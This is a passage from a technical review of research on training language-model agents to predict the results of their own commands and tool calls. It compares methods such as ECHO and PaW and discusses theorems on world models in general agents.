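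ECHO did better than GRPO in every column, but the evidence that it doubled the score on TerminalBench-2.0 is weaker for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-14B. Each agent made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 in all. Qwen3-8B succeeded 12 times (2.70 percent) with GRPO and 23 times (5.17 percent) with ECHO. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, only slightly less than the gain of 2.5 points. Qwen3-14B's gain, from 23 successes to 48, is much harder to attribute to chance. For the model that had learned from demonstrations, ECHO made no real difference, with 35 successes against 34 for GRPO. With three attempts per task, that model did slightly worse with ECHO, solving 13.8 percent of tasks against 14.4 percent with GRPO.

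Most of ECHO's benefit may overlap with what demonstrations provide. Starting from plain Qwen3-8B, ECHO reached about the same scores on the familiar tasks and ITD as GRPO did after 15,000 demonstrations, and it closed half the gap on TerminalBench-2.0. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations give a model both familiarity with terminals and strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop, while ECHO supplies only the familiarity. The scores fit this explanation, but the study did not measure familiarity or strategy separately. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B also reached GRPO's best combined score after 240 training steps instead of 460, and it ran out of time in 9.0 percent of TerminalBench-2.0 attempts instead of 19.8 percent. Qwen3-14B showed neither advantage.

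Zhang and colleagues tested ECHO by training their models for 135 more steps, starting from the versions trained on the expert's actions alone. On TerminalBench-2.0, their 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9.6 percent of single attempts after ECHO, compared with 12.3 percent after plain GRPO. With 16 attempts per task, ECHO did better, at 25.8 percent against 23.6 percent. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt scores were 5.9 and 5.6 percent, not a meaningful difference. Together with Shrivastava and colleagues' own result on the same benchmark, these scores make it doubtful that ECHO helps a demonstration-trained agent solve hard tasks on the first attempt.

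Results outside the terminal are mixed too. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ECHO to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. On questions that require several facts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 18.9 percent without ECHO and 17.7 with it, while an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 35.8 to 38.2. Ran and colleagues think the problem is that most of a search result has no bearing on what the agent does next. Their method scores each retrieved sentence by how probable it makes the agent's actual next response, and trains the model to predict only the highest-scoring sentences. With this method, the smaller model reached 22.1 percent and the larger one 40.5. They acknowledge that a sentence can make a response more probable without having influenced it. Lu and colleagues also consider ECHO's kind of loss poorly suited to observations, because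 tokens that are hard to predict affect training most, and many of those are noise.

### Whose outcomes the agents learned to predict

ECHO trains a model on the results of its own commands, but the prediction test used commands written by Qwen3-32B. Shrivastava and colleagues chose these so that an agent couldn't score well by memorizing its own habits. The choice also limits the test as evidence on the passive-training objection, because the test measures general knowledge of terminals and can't show whether Qwen3-8B has learned what tends to follow from its own typical mistakes.

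Better evidence would come from comparing a model that learns from its own outcomes with one that learns from someone else's. *True Agents Model the World* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, argues that an agent's own outcomes have special value because only prediction during reinforcement learning uses the agent's current behaviour, although synthetic data in earlier phases of training can serve similar purposes. The earlier results on passive learners give some reason to expect this advantage.

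Zhang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison, which gives no sign that a terminal agent gains more from predicting the results of its own commands than from predicting the results of someone else's. One model was trained on demonstrations to predict both the expert's actions and the terminal's responses, and then went through ordinary GRPO. Another was trained only on the expert's actions, and then used ECHO to learn from the terminal's responses to its own commands. On single attempts at TerminalBench-2.0, the first model scored 7.2 percent and the second 5.9 percent at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the scores were 11.0 and 9.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the models learned to predict responses in different phases of training and with very different weights in the loss (1 for responses to the expert's commands, 0.05 for responses to the model's own).

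### Prediction without reward

If knowing the outcomes of commands improves an agent's choices, the agent should get better from training on prediction alone. To test this, Shrivastava and colleagues took their strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO agent, removed the GRPO term and trained it for up to 100 more steps. The agent still ran commands, but it received no signal about whether an attempt had succeeded.

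The agent's success rate on the familiar tasks rose by 3.8 percentage points. The researchers then trained it on unfamiliar collections of tasks, keeping only the attempts in which every command was valid, because it otherwise spent much of the training predicting the results of its own formatting errors. Its success rate rose by 5.2 points on ITD and by 10.0 points on PyTerm, a set of Python scripting tasks where it had started at about 11 percent, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

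Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the kind of feedback explains the difference. A failing Python script prints a traceback that often points directly to what needs changing. TBLite tasks depend more on the state of files, configuration and running processes, most of which the terminal doesn't display unless the agent runs a command to check. An agent can learn to predict the output in these tasks well and still not know what to do next.

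The gain on PyTerm is large enough to take seriously. The gain on familiar tasks and the loss on TBLite are less certain, because the researchers estimate the uncertainty of a score on 100 tasks at about 2.5 points, and they report the best result for each collection rather than the result at a step fixed in advance. The agent had already trained with rewards for 500 steps, so the experiment concerns a competent agent adapting to new tasks, not a beginner learning to act by prediction.

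Training on observations alone has worked badly for beginner models. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict only the observations in their demonstrations, it solved no TerminalBench-2.0 tasks. When they trained a model on the expert's actions first and then on observations alone, its success rate fell from about 9 percent to zero in the second phase. Their training was much heavier than ECHO's 100 extra steps, but it clearly shows that a model can lose the ability to use a terminal while learning to predict what terminals print.

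### Whether the predictions have to be true

When training on outcomes makes an agent more successful, the cause may be something other than what it learned about outcomes. An extra loss has other effects on a model, such as making its choices more varied. A direct check is to train on false outcomes and see whether the benefit disappears.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran this check in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the game's response to an action, rewarding predictions that resembled the true response. In a control run, they rewarded predictions that resembled a real response from another point in play. In a third run, they set the reward by coin flip. None of the three runs rewarded the model for completing chores.

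The untrained model predicted 46 percent of outcomes correctly and completed 11.5 percent of the chores. After training on true outcomes, it predicted 57 percent correctly and completed 37.3 percent of the chores. After training on mismatched outcomes, it predicted 27 percent correctly but still completed 34.6 percent of the chores. The coin-flip model completed 30.4 percent. When the prompt no longer listed the available actions, both control models did better than the model trained on true outcomes.

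The explanation seems to be that the untrained model played so badly that it could improve a lot even from training that taught it nothing true about its environment. It failed to carry out any action in 63 percent of its steps, and it spent a quarter of its steps going round in circles. All three kinds of training greatly reduced both problems. Che and colleagues also found that the trained models weighed alternatives more often before acting.

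This doesn't refute ECHO. Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with agents that had received just as much training with rewards, and those agents should already have learned to avoid invalid commands. Che and colleagues themselves point to an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning. But running ECHO with the terminal's responses swapped between rollouts would settle the matter, and Shrivastava and colleagues don't report that control. In the abstract of their conference version, they say only that learning to predict the terminal is "plausibly" what improves the agent's sense of which actions will succeed.

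Zhang and colleagues swapped responses, though in demonstrations rather than the model's own rollouts. Single-attempt success fell from 7.9 to 3.7 percent when they paired the expert's commands with output from other sessions, but stayed at 7.9 percent when they replaced the output with production logs unrelated to the commands. Plausible but false outcomes were therefore harmful, but true ones were no more useful than irrelevant text. This comparison came before any reinforcement learning, and in the main experiments true observations helped only after that training.

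### What developers disclose

These experiments use small models, so the objection depends partly on whether the companies that build the largest agents also train them on outcomes. Practical advice has mostly been against it, and many developers are taught to mask tool results. Verma, in *What Broke & Why*, calls masking non-negotiable when a model learns from recorded agent sessions, and warns that a model trained to predict tool results will invent a web page or a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool. ECHO's results suggest that this fear is exaggerated when prediction is given a small weight during reinforcement learning, since an agent that habitually made up its terminal output could hardly have solved more tasks.

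At least one large developer trains models on tool outputs at scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models that Alibaba's Qwen team built to predict how environments respond, using more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, code repositories, search engines, phones and other systems. Some of the recordings come from the company's own agents during routine model development. To avoid training on output that teaches nothing new, the team masks all but 5 percent of the tokens in responses that echo the request and all but 10 percent in other boilerplate. It also reports that training models to predict environment responses prepares them well to act as agents later.

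Qwen's disclosure describes models that learn from recordings, so the actions whose results they predict were mostly chosen by other agents or by people, whereas ECHO trains an agent on the results of its own actions. The objection would class Qwen's method as passive training, though on an enormous and well-chosen record. The disclosure does not establish that the Qwen models people use as agents learn to predict the results of their own actions during reinforcement learning, and it is not evidence of what other developers do. Microsoft has contributed ECHO to OpenEnv, an open standard for training environments that Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Meta's PyTorch team also support. Any developer that uses the standard can now train on its agents' own outcomes with a small change to the loss, but this does not show that any commercial agent has been trained this way.

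## Whether better choices show knowledge of effects

GRPO made Shrivastava and colleagues' agents much better at terminal tasks but barely changed how well they predicted terminal output. The agents may have learned more about their commands in a form that the prediction test didn't measure, or they may have already known roughly what the commands do and learned to use that knowledge. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a model like Qwen3-8B because nobody knows exactly what it believed before training or what it should have believed.

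In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building a world small enough to calculate both. They found that reward can improve a model's choices without any sign of better beliefs. But a theorem from Google DeepMind shows that an agent that does well at enough different goals must have information about what its actions do, which limits how far choices can improve without that information.

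### A key that usually opens the chest

The agent in the experiment plays short text puzzles. One to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving within a step limit. In a normal game, the chest's usual tool, a key, works 80 percent of the time, and the other tool, such as a hammer, does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always works. Every failure prints "nothing", so when the key fails, the agent can't tell from the message whether the game is normal or changed.

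Suppose locks change in 5 percent of games. By Bayes' rule, after *k* failures of the key,

*P*(changed) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

One failure gives 0.05/0.24, or 21 percent. Two failures give 57 percent and three give 87 percent.

Because a good key sometimes jams, the hammer can be the better choice even when the lock probably hasn't changed. If the agent has one try left and the probability of a changed lock is *p*, the agent wins with probability *p* using the hammer and 0.8 × (1 − *p*) using the key. The hammer is better when *p* exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

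Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games by a scripted player. The player knew how often locks change but not whether the lock in front of it had changed, so it had none of the private information that misleads the imitator in Ortega and colleagues' button example. After each failure, it switched to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed, which was 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. This is a poor way to play, but it makes the player's choices reflect its belief.

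The models learned these numbers almost exactly. They gave the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two. They also switched more readily for locks that change more often. For rules that appeared often in the games, their average error was under two percentage points. So passive training gave the models well-calibrated responses to failure, but they may only have copied how often the player switched, without representing anything about locks.

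### What reward training changed

The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles of the same kind. The table compares the percentage of the bet placed on the hammer with the correct belief that the lock has changed.

| How often the lock changes | Failures so far | Correct belief | Bet on hammer before GRPO | Bet on hammer after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21 | 22 | 10 |
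| 5% | 2 | 57 | 56 | 77 |
| 30% | 1 | 68 | 67 | 84 |

In each row the model moved toward the better bet. It became less likely to switch where the key was still the right choice. GRPO also made the models more likely to switch where the hammer was the right choice, even though the key worked in most of the games they won. On new puzzles, training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible player.

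A model can win more games by choosing the hammer more often, even if its estimate of whether the lock has changed gets no better. With one try left after two failures, the hammer wins 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent. A model that chooses the hammer 56 percent of the time wins 47 percent of such games. Choosing it 77 percent of the time raises this to 52 percent, and always choosing it raises it to 57 percent.

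Once training rewards decisiveness, we can no longer tell how confident a model is from its choice of tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that GRPO "does not make the model a better Bayesian", and the trained model's 77 percent is much worse than the base model's 56 percent if read as a belief. But a player with perfect beliefs who always took the better bet would score 0 percent after one failure and 100 percent after two, and would look even less calibrated on this measure. The trained models might therefore have kept, improved or lost their old estimates.

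The result therefore shows that reward can improve choices when the relevant estimates are already good, but not how GRPO affected those estimates. One could test this by asking the models, before and after GRPO, to predict the game's response to each tool. After two failures, a well-informed model should expect the hammer to work 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent, regardless of which tool it would choose.

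### Actions too rare to reinforce

The base models in these runs already tried the hammer fairly often at the right moments. A further set of runs replaced most of the scripted player's games with those of a stubborn player, who tries the key at least four times before switching, which is too late to win under the step limits in GRPO training. At the mildest setting, 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch to the hammer, and nine of ten runs with groups of four attempts learned to switch. When the switch appeared in 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and GRPO reduced the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

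GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so games with a changed lock don't affect the model unless in at least one attempt it tries the hammer in time. Meanwhile, the many games with normal locks keep reinforcing use of the key.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would learn by counting successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins. If each attempt has probability *q* of doing so, a group of *N* attempts is successful with probability

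1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

The researchers measured *q* on the base model for each puzzle and added up these probabilities over all the groups in a run to get the expected number of successful groups. A run had even odds of learning to switch when this number was about 35. The chance was about one in ten when it was 10, and about nine in ten when it was 80.

Extra successes in a group add little, since one is enough to set up the comparison. Suppose *q* is 1 percent and the budget is 64 attempts. Sixteen groups of four produce an expected 0.63 groups with at least one success, while a single group of 64 produces 0.47. The difference matters more with very large groups. A standard run has 102,400 attempts, so groups of 256 cover only 400 puzzles, of which about 20 have a changed lock. Such a run can't expect 35 successful groups however often the model tries the hammer, and only one in ten such runs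 learned to switch. When the researchers showed the same 400 puzzles eight times each, all ten runs learned.

The count also explains the 90 failures. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appears in 1 of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. GRPO needed longer runs to discover this action, which it had seemed unable to learn. The figure of 35 shouldn't be applied to terminal agents, because even in this small world a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised it two- to threefold. But counting groups predicted success better than counting attempts or puzzles in all thirteen training recipes tested.

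The researchers tested nine pairs of obstacle and usual tool, and in most runs the model learned to switch tools either for all nine or for none. Of the 210 runs in which they varied how rare the switch was, the model learned to switch for no pairs in 138, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one fails.

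That finding complicates the passive-training objection. The model needed a good number of first-person successes, but not one for every action it learned to use. The pretraining games also gave it information about what the alternative tools do. The stubborn player in those games eventually switches too, and when it does on a changed lock, the tool works. The games therefore contained plenty of evidence of the tool's effect, but rarely showed anyone using it early. Most likely, GRPO taught the models when to use tools whose effects they had already learned from another player's games.

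It's unclear how much of this holds for large models, because the biggest model in the experiments had only 85 million parameters. The researchers also tested single decisions with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining. As their account predicts, it was less likely to abandon a tool after one failure when its prior for that tool was stronger. They couldn't train it with GRPO on the puzzles, because even its final version won only 60 percent of normal games. Nearly all of its losses came from replies that weren't valid actions.

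### What competence at many goals requires

A model can win more puzzles without learning more about keys, but the puzzles pose only one kind of goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of goals unless its choices contain an accurate model of its environment. Their proof makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

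They do make strong assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A real terminal can break the last condition, because deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone. They also assume that the agent receives a goal as an input and, in the original version, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

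A goal can be a sequence of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. The depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of the best possible agent's success rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small family of them.

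Richens and colleagues extract the agent's predictions by offering it bets. Suppose a download command works 80 percent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to learn it from the agent's behaviour. The observer asks the agent to run the command ten times and gives it two ways to meet its goal, which are to get at most *r* successes or to get more than *r*. The agent has to commit to one option with its first action, which is different for each.

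For *r* = 7, "more than seven" comes true 68 percent of the time, so a perfect agent bets on it. For *r* = 8, "more than eight" comes true only 38 percent of the time, so the agent bets on "at most eight". An observer who raises *r* step by step sees the agent switch bets at 8 and can conclude that the command's success rate is between about 74 and 84 percent, without the agent ever stating a probability. More repetitions narrow this range, and the observer can build a complete model of the environment by repeating the procedure for every action in every state.

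A less than perfect agent may change sides a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the download command, with *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even with δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.18 at depth 101 and keeps shrinking as the goals get longer.

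The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If an action has some consequence once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing that a command occasionally destroys something.

### Agents that look one step ahead

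At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no guarantee. To check whether this was a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues separately analyzed agents whose goals concern only the next state. They proved that one can't recover anything useful about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect.

In the earlier coding example, an agent with one command left only needs to know that `pip install pyyaml` is more likely to work than `pip install yaml`. It would make the same choice whether the success rates were 95 and 0 percent or 60 and 50 percent. A ranking is enough for this choice, but the bets on ten downloads require something close to the actual number.

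The last decision in the chest puzzle is nearly of this kind. If a fully decisive model uses the key after one failure and the hammer after two, this shows only that it acts as if the probability of a changed lock were below 0.44 after one failure and above 0.44 after two. Richens and colleagues' method suggests a way to learn more from the same model, by varying the bets until it switches from one side to the other. But the model would first have to be able to interpret new goals, and the models in the experiment could pursue only one goal.

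Most terminal tasks take many steps, so the exception for one-step agents doesn't cover them directly. But a task with a single fixed goal may not require much knowledge either, since an agent can memorize a sequence of commands that usually works. Under this theorem, an agent needs a world model when it has to do well at many long goals that depend on the same actions in different ways.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

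Language-model agents usually choose their words with some randomness, and a terminal shows them only part of the machine's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomized agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two sides of every bet achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet we can learn nothing from its choices about what it knows.

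Cifuentes also shows that the bets can be much simpler. Each can offer a choice between just two sequences, such as one success or five failures in a row, instead of an either-or goal with a huge number of acceptable sequences. The conclusion therefore holds for agents with a narrower range of abilities. With these bets, the error for agents that don't randomize shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√*n*.

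The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. To win the bets in that proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the required events have happened, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

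Both points matter for terminal agents. Their reward often depends on the machine's actual state, because the verifier runs its own tests on the files. In that respect, terminal agents resemble the agents in the proof. But they have a limited number of turns, so they can't act at random until something works.

### Competence and where it came from

Current agents are competent at tasks long enough to make the theorem's conclusion plausible. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organization METR that public models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's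 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every four months, and its November update adds tasks that take people far longer. A model that could only repeat memorized command sequences would be unlikely to keep succeeding as tasks got longer.

However, a time horizon can't go straight into the formula, because it measures hours of human work, not a number of subgoals. Those hours also aren't an even scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The failure rate is also a problem because, if a perfect agent would always succeed, a model at its time horizon has a δ of one half,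 the point at which Cifuentes' guarantee for randomized agents stops holding.

Performance also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In a breakdown by type of task, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. These agents do not strictly meet the theorem's condition, which is competence at every goal in the family.

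Agents that fail at some goals may still have learned the effects of their actions. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. It seems reasonable to expect something similar of a terminal agent that succeeds at many long tasks and fails at others. This is an extrapolation from a toy environment, but it seems more plausible than the agent handling many unfamiliar tasks without information about what its commands do.

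Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can extract a world model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses one to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

The theorem also applies regardless of how the agent got the information. The agents in the 20-state test learned from records of random actions, and they became more competent as the records got longer. This training was passive, but the conditions were favourable because the random actions made the data varied and the environment had no hidden facts of the kind that mislead Ortega and colleagues' imitator.

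A commercial agent goes through pretraining, then usually some imitation of demonstrations, and then reinforcement learning. Its success at long tasks is good evidence that it gained knowledge of effects during this training, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied that knowledge. In the chest puzzles, the models had most of what they needed before GRPO began.

To see what reinforcement learning contributes, one could offer a model the same bets before and after training. But an agent that understands its environment and plans badly will also choose badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so their method can underestimate what it knows. If reinforcement learning improved the agent's planning, its choices would reveal more knowledge even if it had learned nothing new about the environment. A fair comparison also needs a test that doesn't depend on planning, in which the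 model predicts what a given action will do.

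## Training models to predict what their code and searches return

How well a model can predict a command's result depends heavily on the command. Montgomery, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this in *ObsSpec* while looking for a way to speed up agentic training. In their system, a small second model predicts what the terminal will print so that the agent can start its next step early. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards that step.

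The second model has only 0.6 billion parameters and learns from the output of the agent's own commands. It predicted 66.4 percent of outputs exactly. Its accuracy was 80.0 percent for `cat`, which prints a file, because the agent had often written or read the same file earlier. Its accuracy for Python programs was 48.5 percent. The output of `mkdir`, which creates a directory and normally prints nothing, is easy to predict, while the output of `date` is nearly impossible to predict.

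An agent can't learn much from predicting the output of `mkdir` or `date`. Predicting the output of a Python program is more promising, since it can require working out what the program does. Developers who want to train agents on outcomes therefore need to know which ones an agent can learn something useful from.

### Forth problems with hidden tests

Prime Intellect applied ECHO's extra loss in two practice environments, one governed by strict rules and one that mostly returns facts. In the first, the agent works on programming problems in Forth, a language that models handle poorly. It has tools to compile its program and see the compiler's messages, run the program on inputs it chooses, and search the official documentation.

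Hidden tests determine the reward, and the harness uploads them only after the attempt ends, so the agent can't keep submitting programs until the tests pass. It has to invent its own inputs, decide what the program should print, and compare that with the actual output.

The agents trained on difficulty levels 0 to 5, and Prime Intellect tested them on level 6. After 500 steps of training with Qwen3-4B, agents earned about the same reward on the training problems with or without the prediction loss, but those trained with it did clearly better on level 6. Most of this benefit seems to come from predicting compiler messages and program output, since adding the documentation to the prediction targets made little difference.

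The evidence is preliminary. Prime Intellect presents training curves, apparently from one run per setting, and it was still changing the environment between experiments. The benefit depended on how many turns the agents had. When Prime Intellect limited attempts to 10 turns instead of 200, practice rewards went up, but no agent improved on level 6, with or without prediction.

GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters, was less stable in training. With a prediction weight of 0.05, its Forth scores began to collapse after about 50 steps, but its scores on other tests held up. With a weight of 0.005, it did better on unseen Forth problems than an agent trained on reward alone, and it submitted fewer programs that failed to compile. But after about 500 steps, its test score suddenly dropped. By then it had seen each of the 419 practice problems nearly ten times, so it may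 have overfitted, but Prime Intellect can't rule out a random crash.

Training had worked for Qwen3-4B with a weight of 1.0, 200 times as high. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-4.5-Air is unusually sensitive to the weight. The two models were also trained with different optimizers (signSGD for GLM-4.5-Air, Muon for Qwen3-4B), which could equally explain the difference.

### Effects on other tasks

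Prime Intellect also tested the Forth agents on web search, the word-guessing game Wordle and a general test of tool use. The table compares agents trained with prediction with those trained on reward alone.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, 500 steps | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 steps, 200 turns | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 steps, 10 turns | GLM-4.5-Air, weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder Forth | Better | Better, except in a run that collapsed | No agent improved | Better until about step 500 |
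| Web search | Better | Worse | Worse, then level | No worse |
| General tool use | Worse | Worse | Better | No worse |
| Wordle | Better | Better | Better | No worse |

The search test scores probably reflect a habit of looking things up. In the 500-step runs, prediction training made agents consult the Forth documentation more often. An agent with that habit also sends more web searches, which is most of what the search test requires. In the 1,000-step runs, the agents trained with prediction soon almost stopped consulting the documentation, and their search scores fell behind. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether knowledge of outcomes carries over.

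Prediction helped in every Qwen3-4B setting on Wordle, where a player has few guesses and benefits from thinking ahead about what each one could reveal. Prime Intellect didn't test whether better foresight caused the improvement.

### Rules and facts

Prime Intellect expected prediction to help less in its second practice environment, where agents answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. Much of the text a search returns is text the agent could hardly have known in advance. At first the results contradicted this expectation. An agent trained with a prediction weight of 0.05 did better on unseen search questions than one trained on reward alone.

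Shortly before step 600, however, the agent's scores on unseen questions crashed while its reward on the practice questions climbed faster than before. Prime Intellect says this happened after about one pass through the data, but it also reports 2,230 questions and 16 questions per step. At that rate a pass takes about 140 steps, so the agent had probably seen each question about four times.

The proposed explanation is that some outputs follow rules and others can only be memorized. In Forth, `7 dup * .` copies the 7, multiplies the two copies and prints 49. A model that has learned what `dup` and `*` do can predict that `8 dup * .` prints 64, even without having trained on that line. But a web page that gives the opening date of one bridge doesn't help a model predict when another bridge opened. A model can still learn how people write about bridges on its first pass through such pages.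 When training repeats the same pages, memorizing the dates becomes the easier way to reduce the loss.

Prime Intellect therefore recommends training only once on outputs that can be memorized, while outputs that follow rules can be repeated many times. A Qwen3-4B agent that predicted only compiler and program output showed no overfitting after 38 passes through the Forth problems. An agent that also predicted the documentation collapsed after about 600 steps, which fits the explanation, since documentation is easy to memorize. GLM-4.5-Air's result fits it less well, because that model predicted only code output and its score still dropped after ten passes.

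Another finding may explain why search results helped at first. Prime Intellect measured how well Qwen3-4B predicted Wikipedia passages before and after training. Training on reward alone made little difference, but adding prediction improved the results in every environment, even when the model practised only on Wordle and general tool use. Wordle feedback contains no encyclopedia articles, so the training must have restored some predictive ability that the model had gained in pretraining and later lost. The runs were very short and the test used only 200 passages. But if the finding holds, part of the benefit of training a model on its own outcomes comes from recovering what it had learned from other people's text, which is a problem for the passive-training objection.

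### Product codes and prices

Some outputs contain no facts worth memorizing. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The search pages are full of product codes such as B07DKGJR74. An agent can know what a click will do and still have no way to predict these codes.

Ordinary prediction training handles such text badly, as Lu and colleagues show. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*. The strength with which each loss pushes up that token's score is

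ordinary loss, −log *p*: 1 − *p*

alternative loss, 1 − *p*: *p*(1 − *p*)

The ordinary loss gives a token from a random code with *p* = 0.001 a push of 0.999, and a more learnable token with *p* = 0.1 a push of 0.9. The random token thus gets a slightly stronger push, and keeps getting it until the model has memorized the code. With the alternative loss, the push falls to about 0.001 for the random token and 0.09 for the learnable one, so the learnable token counts 90 times as much.

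Lu and colleagues use the alternative loss in their method, PaW, which trains an agent on reward and prediction together. They also clip the loss by dropping every token to which the model already assigns a probability above 0.2. PaW trains the agent to predict outcomes only for the 75 percent of actions about which it was least certain, and reduces the weight on prediction as the agent succeeds more often. The weight is 0.75 when two of eight attempts at a task succeed and zero when all eight do.

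Among the 1,000 least predictable tokens in a sample of WebShop pages, 81 percent were surface noise, mostly product codes, and only 0.2 percent mattered for the task. The filter works less well near its cutoff of 0.2, since 79 percent of the tokens just above it were codes, numbers or prices. The tokens just below the cutoff are presumably similar, and the clipped loss trains the model most strongly on those.

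PaW still improved the agents. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 percent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent in WebShop. On questions that require searching, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained only about one percentage point over GRPO. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, the gains were 3.0 and 1.7 points. The gains on search may be smaller because much of the returned text can only be memorized.

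The largest gain was for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which rarely completed a WebShop purchase and so rarely earned a reward. Its success rate was 4.0 percent with GRPO and 62.2 percent with PaW, because PaW let it learn from failed attempts until some began to succeed.

Lu and colleagues also tested pairing actions with the wrong outcomes, a check missing from the ECHO experiments. Success was 72.2 percent in ALFWorld and 61.2 percent in WebShop, close to GRPO alone. Che and colleagues had found that false outcomes helped almost as much as true ones in ALFWorld, but their agents received no reward for completing chores. True outcomes seem to matter once reward has taught an agent the basics.

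PaW's agents also became better at predicting the results of their actions. Given an action in an unfamiliar ALFWorld situation, the untrained model picked the correct result from eight options 28 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after GRPO and 42 percent after GRPO with PaW. With 256 test cases, the drop could be due to chance, but the rise is too large for that. As with the terminal agents, training on reward alone did not improve prediction.

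### How much weight prediction can bear

When Lu and colleagues replaced their clipped loss with the ordinary one, success rates fell below those of GRPO alone, to 68.5 percent in ALFWorld and 57.2 percent in WebShop. They attribute the drop to noisy tokens. The weight given to prediction may matter just as much, because PaW's starts near 1 when an agent is failing, whereas ECHO's is normally 0.05 or less.

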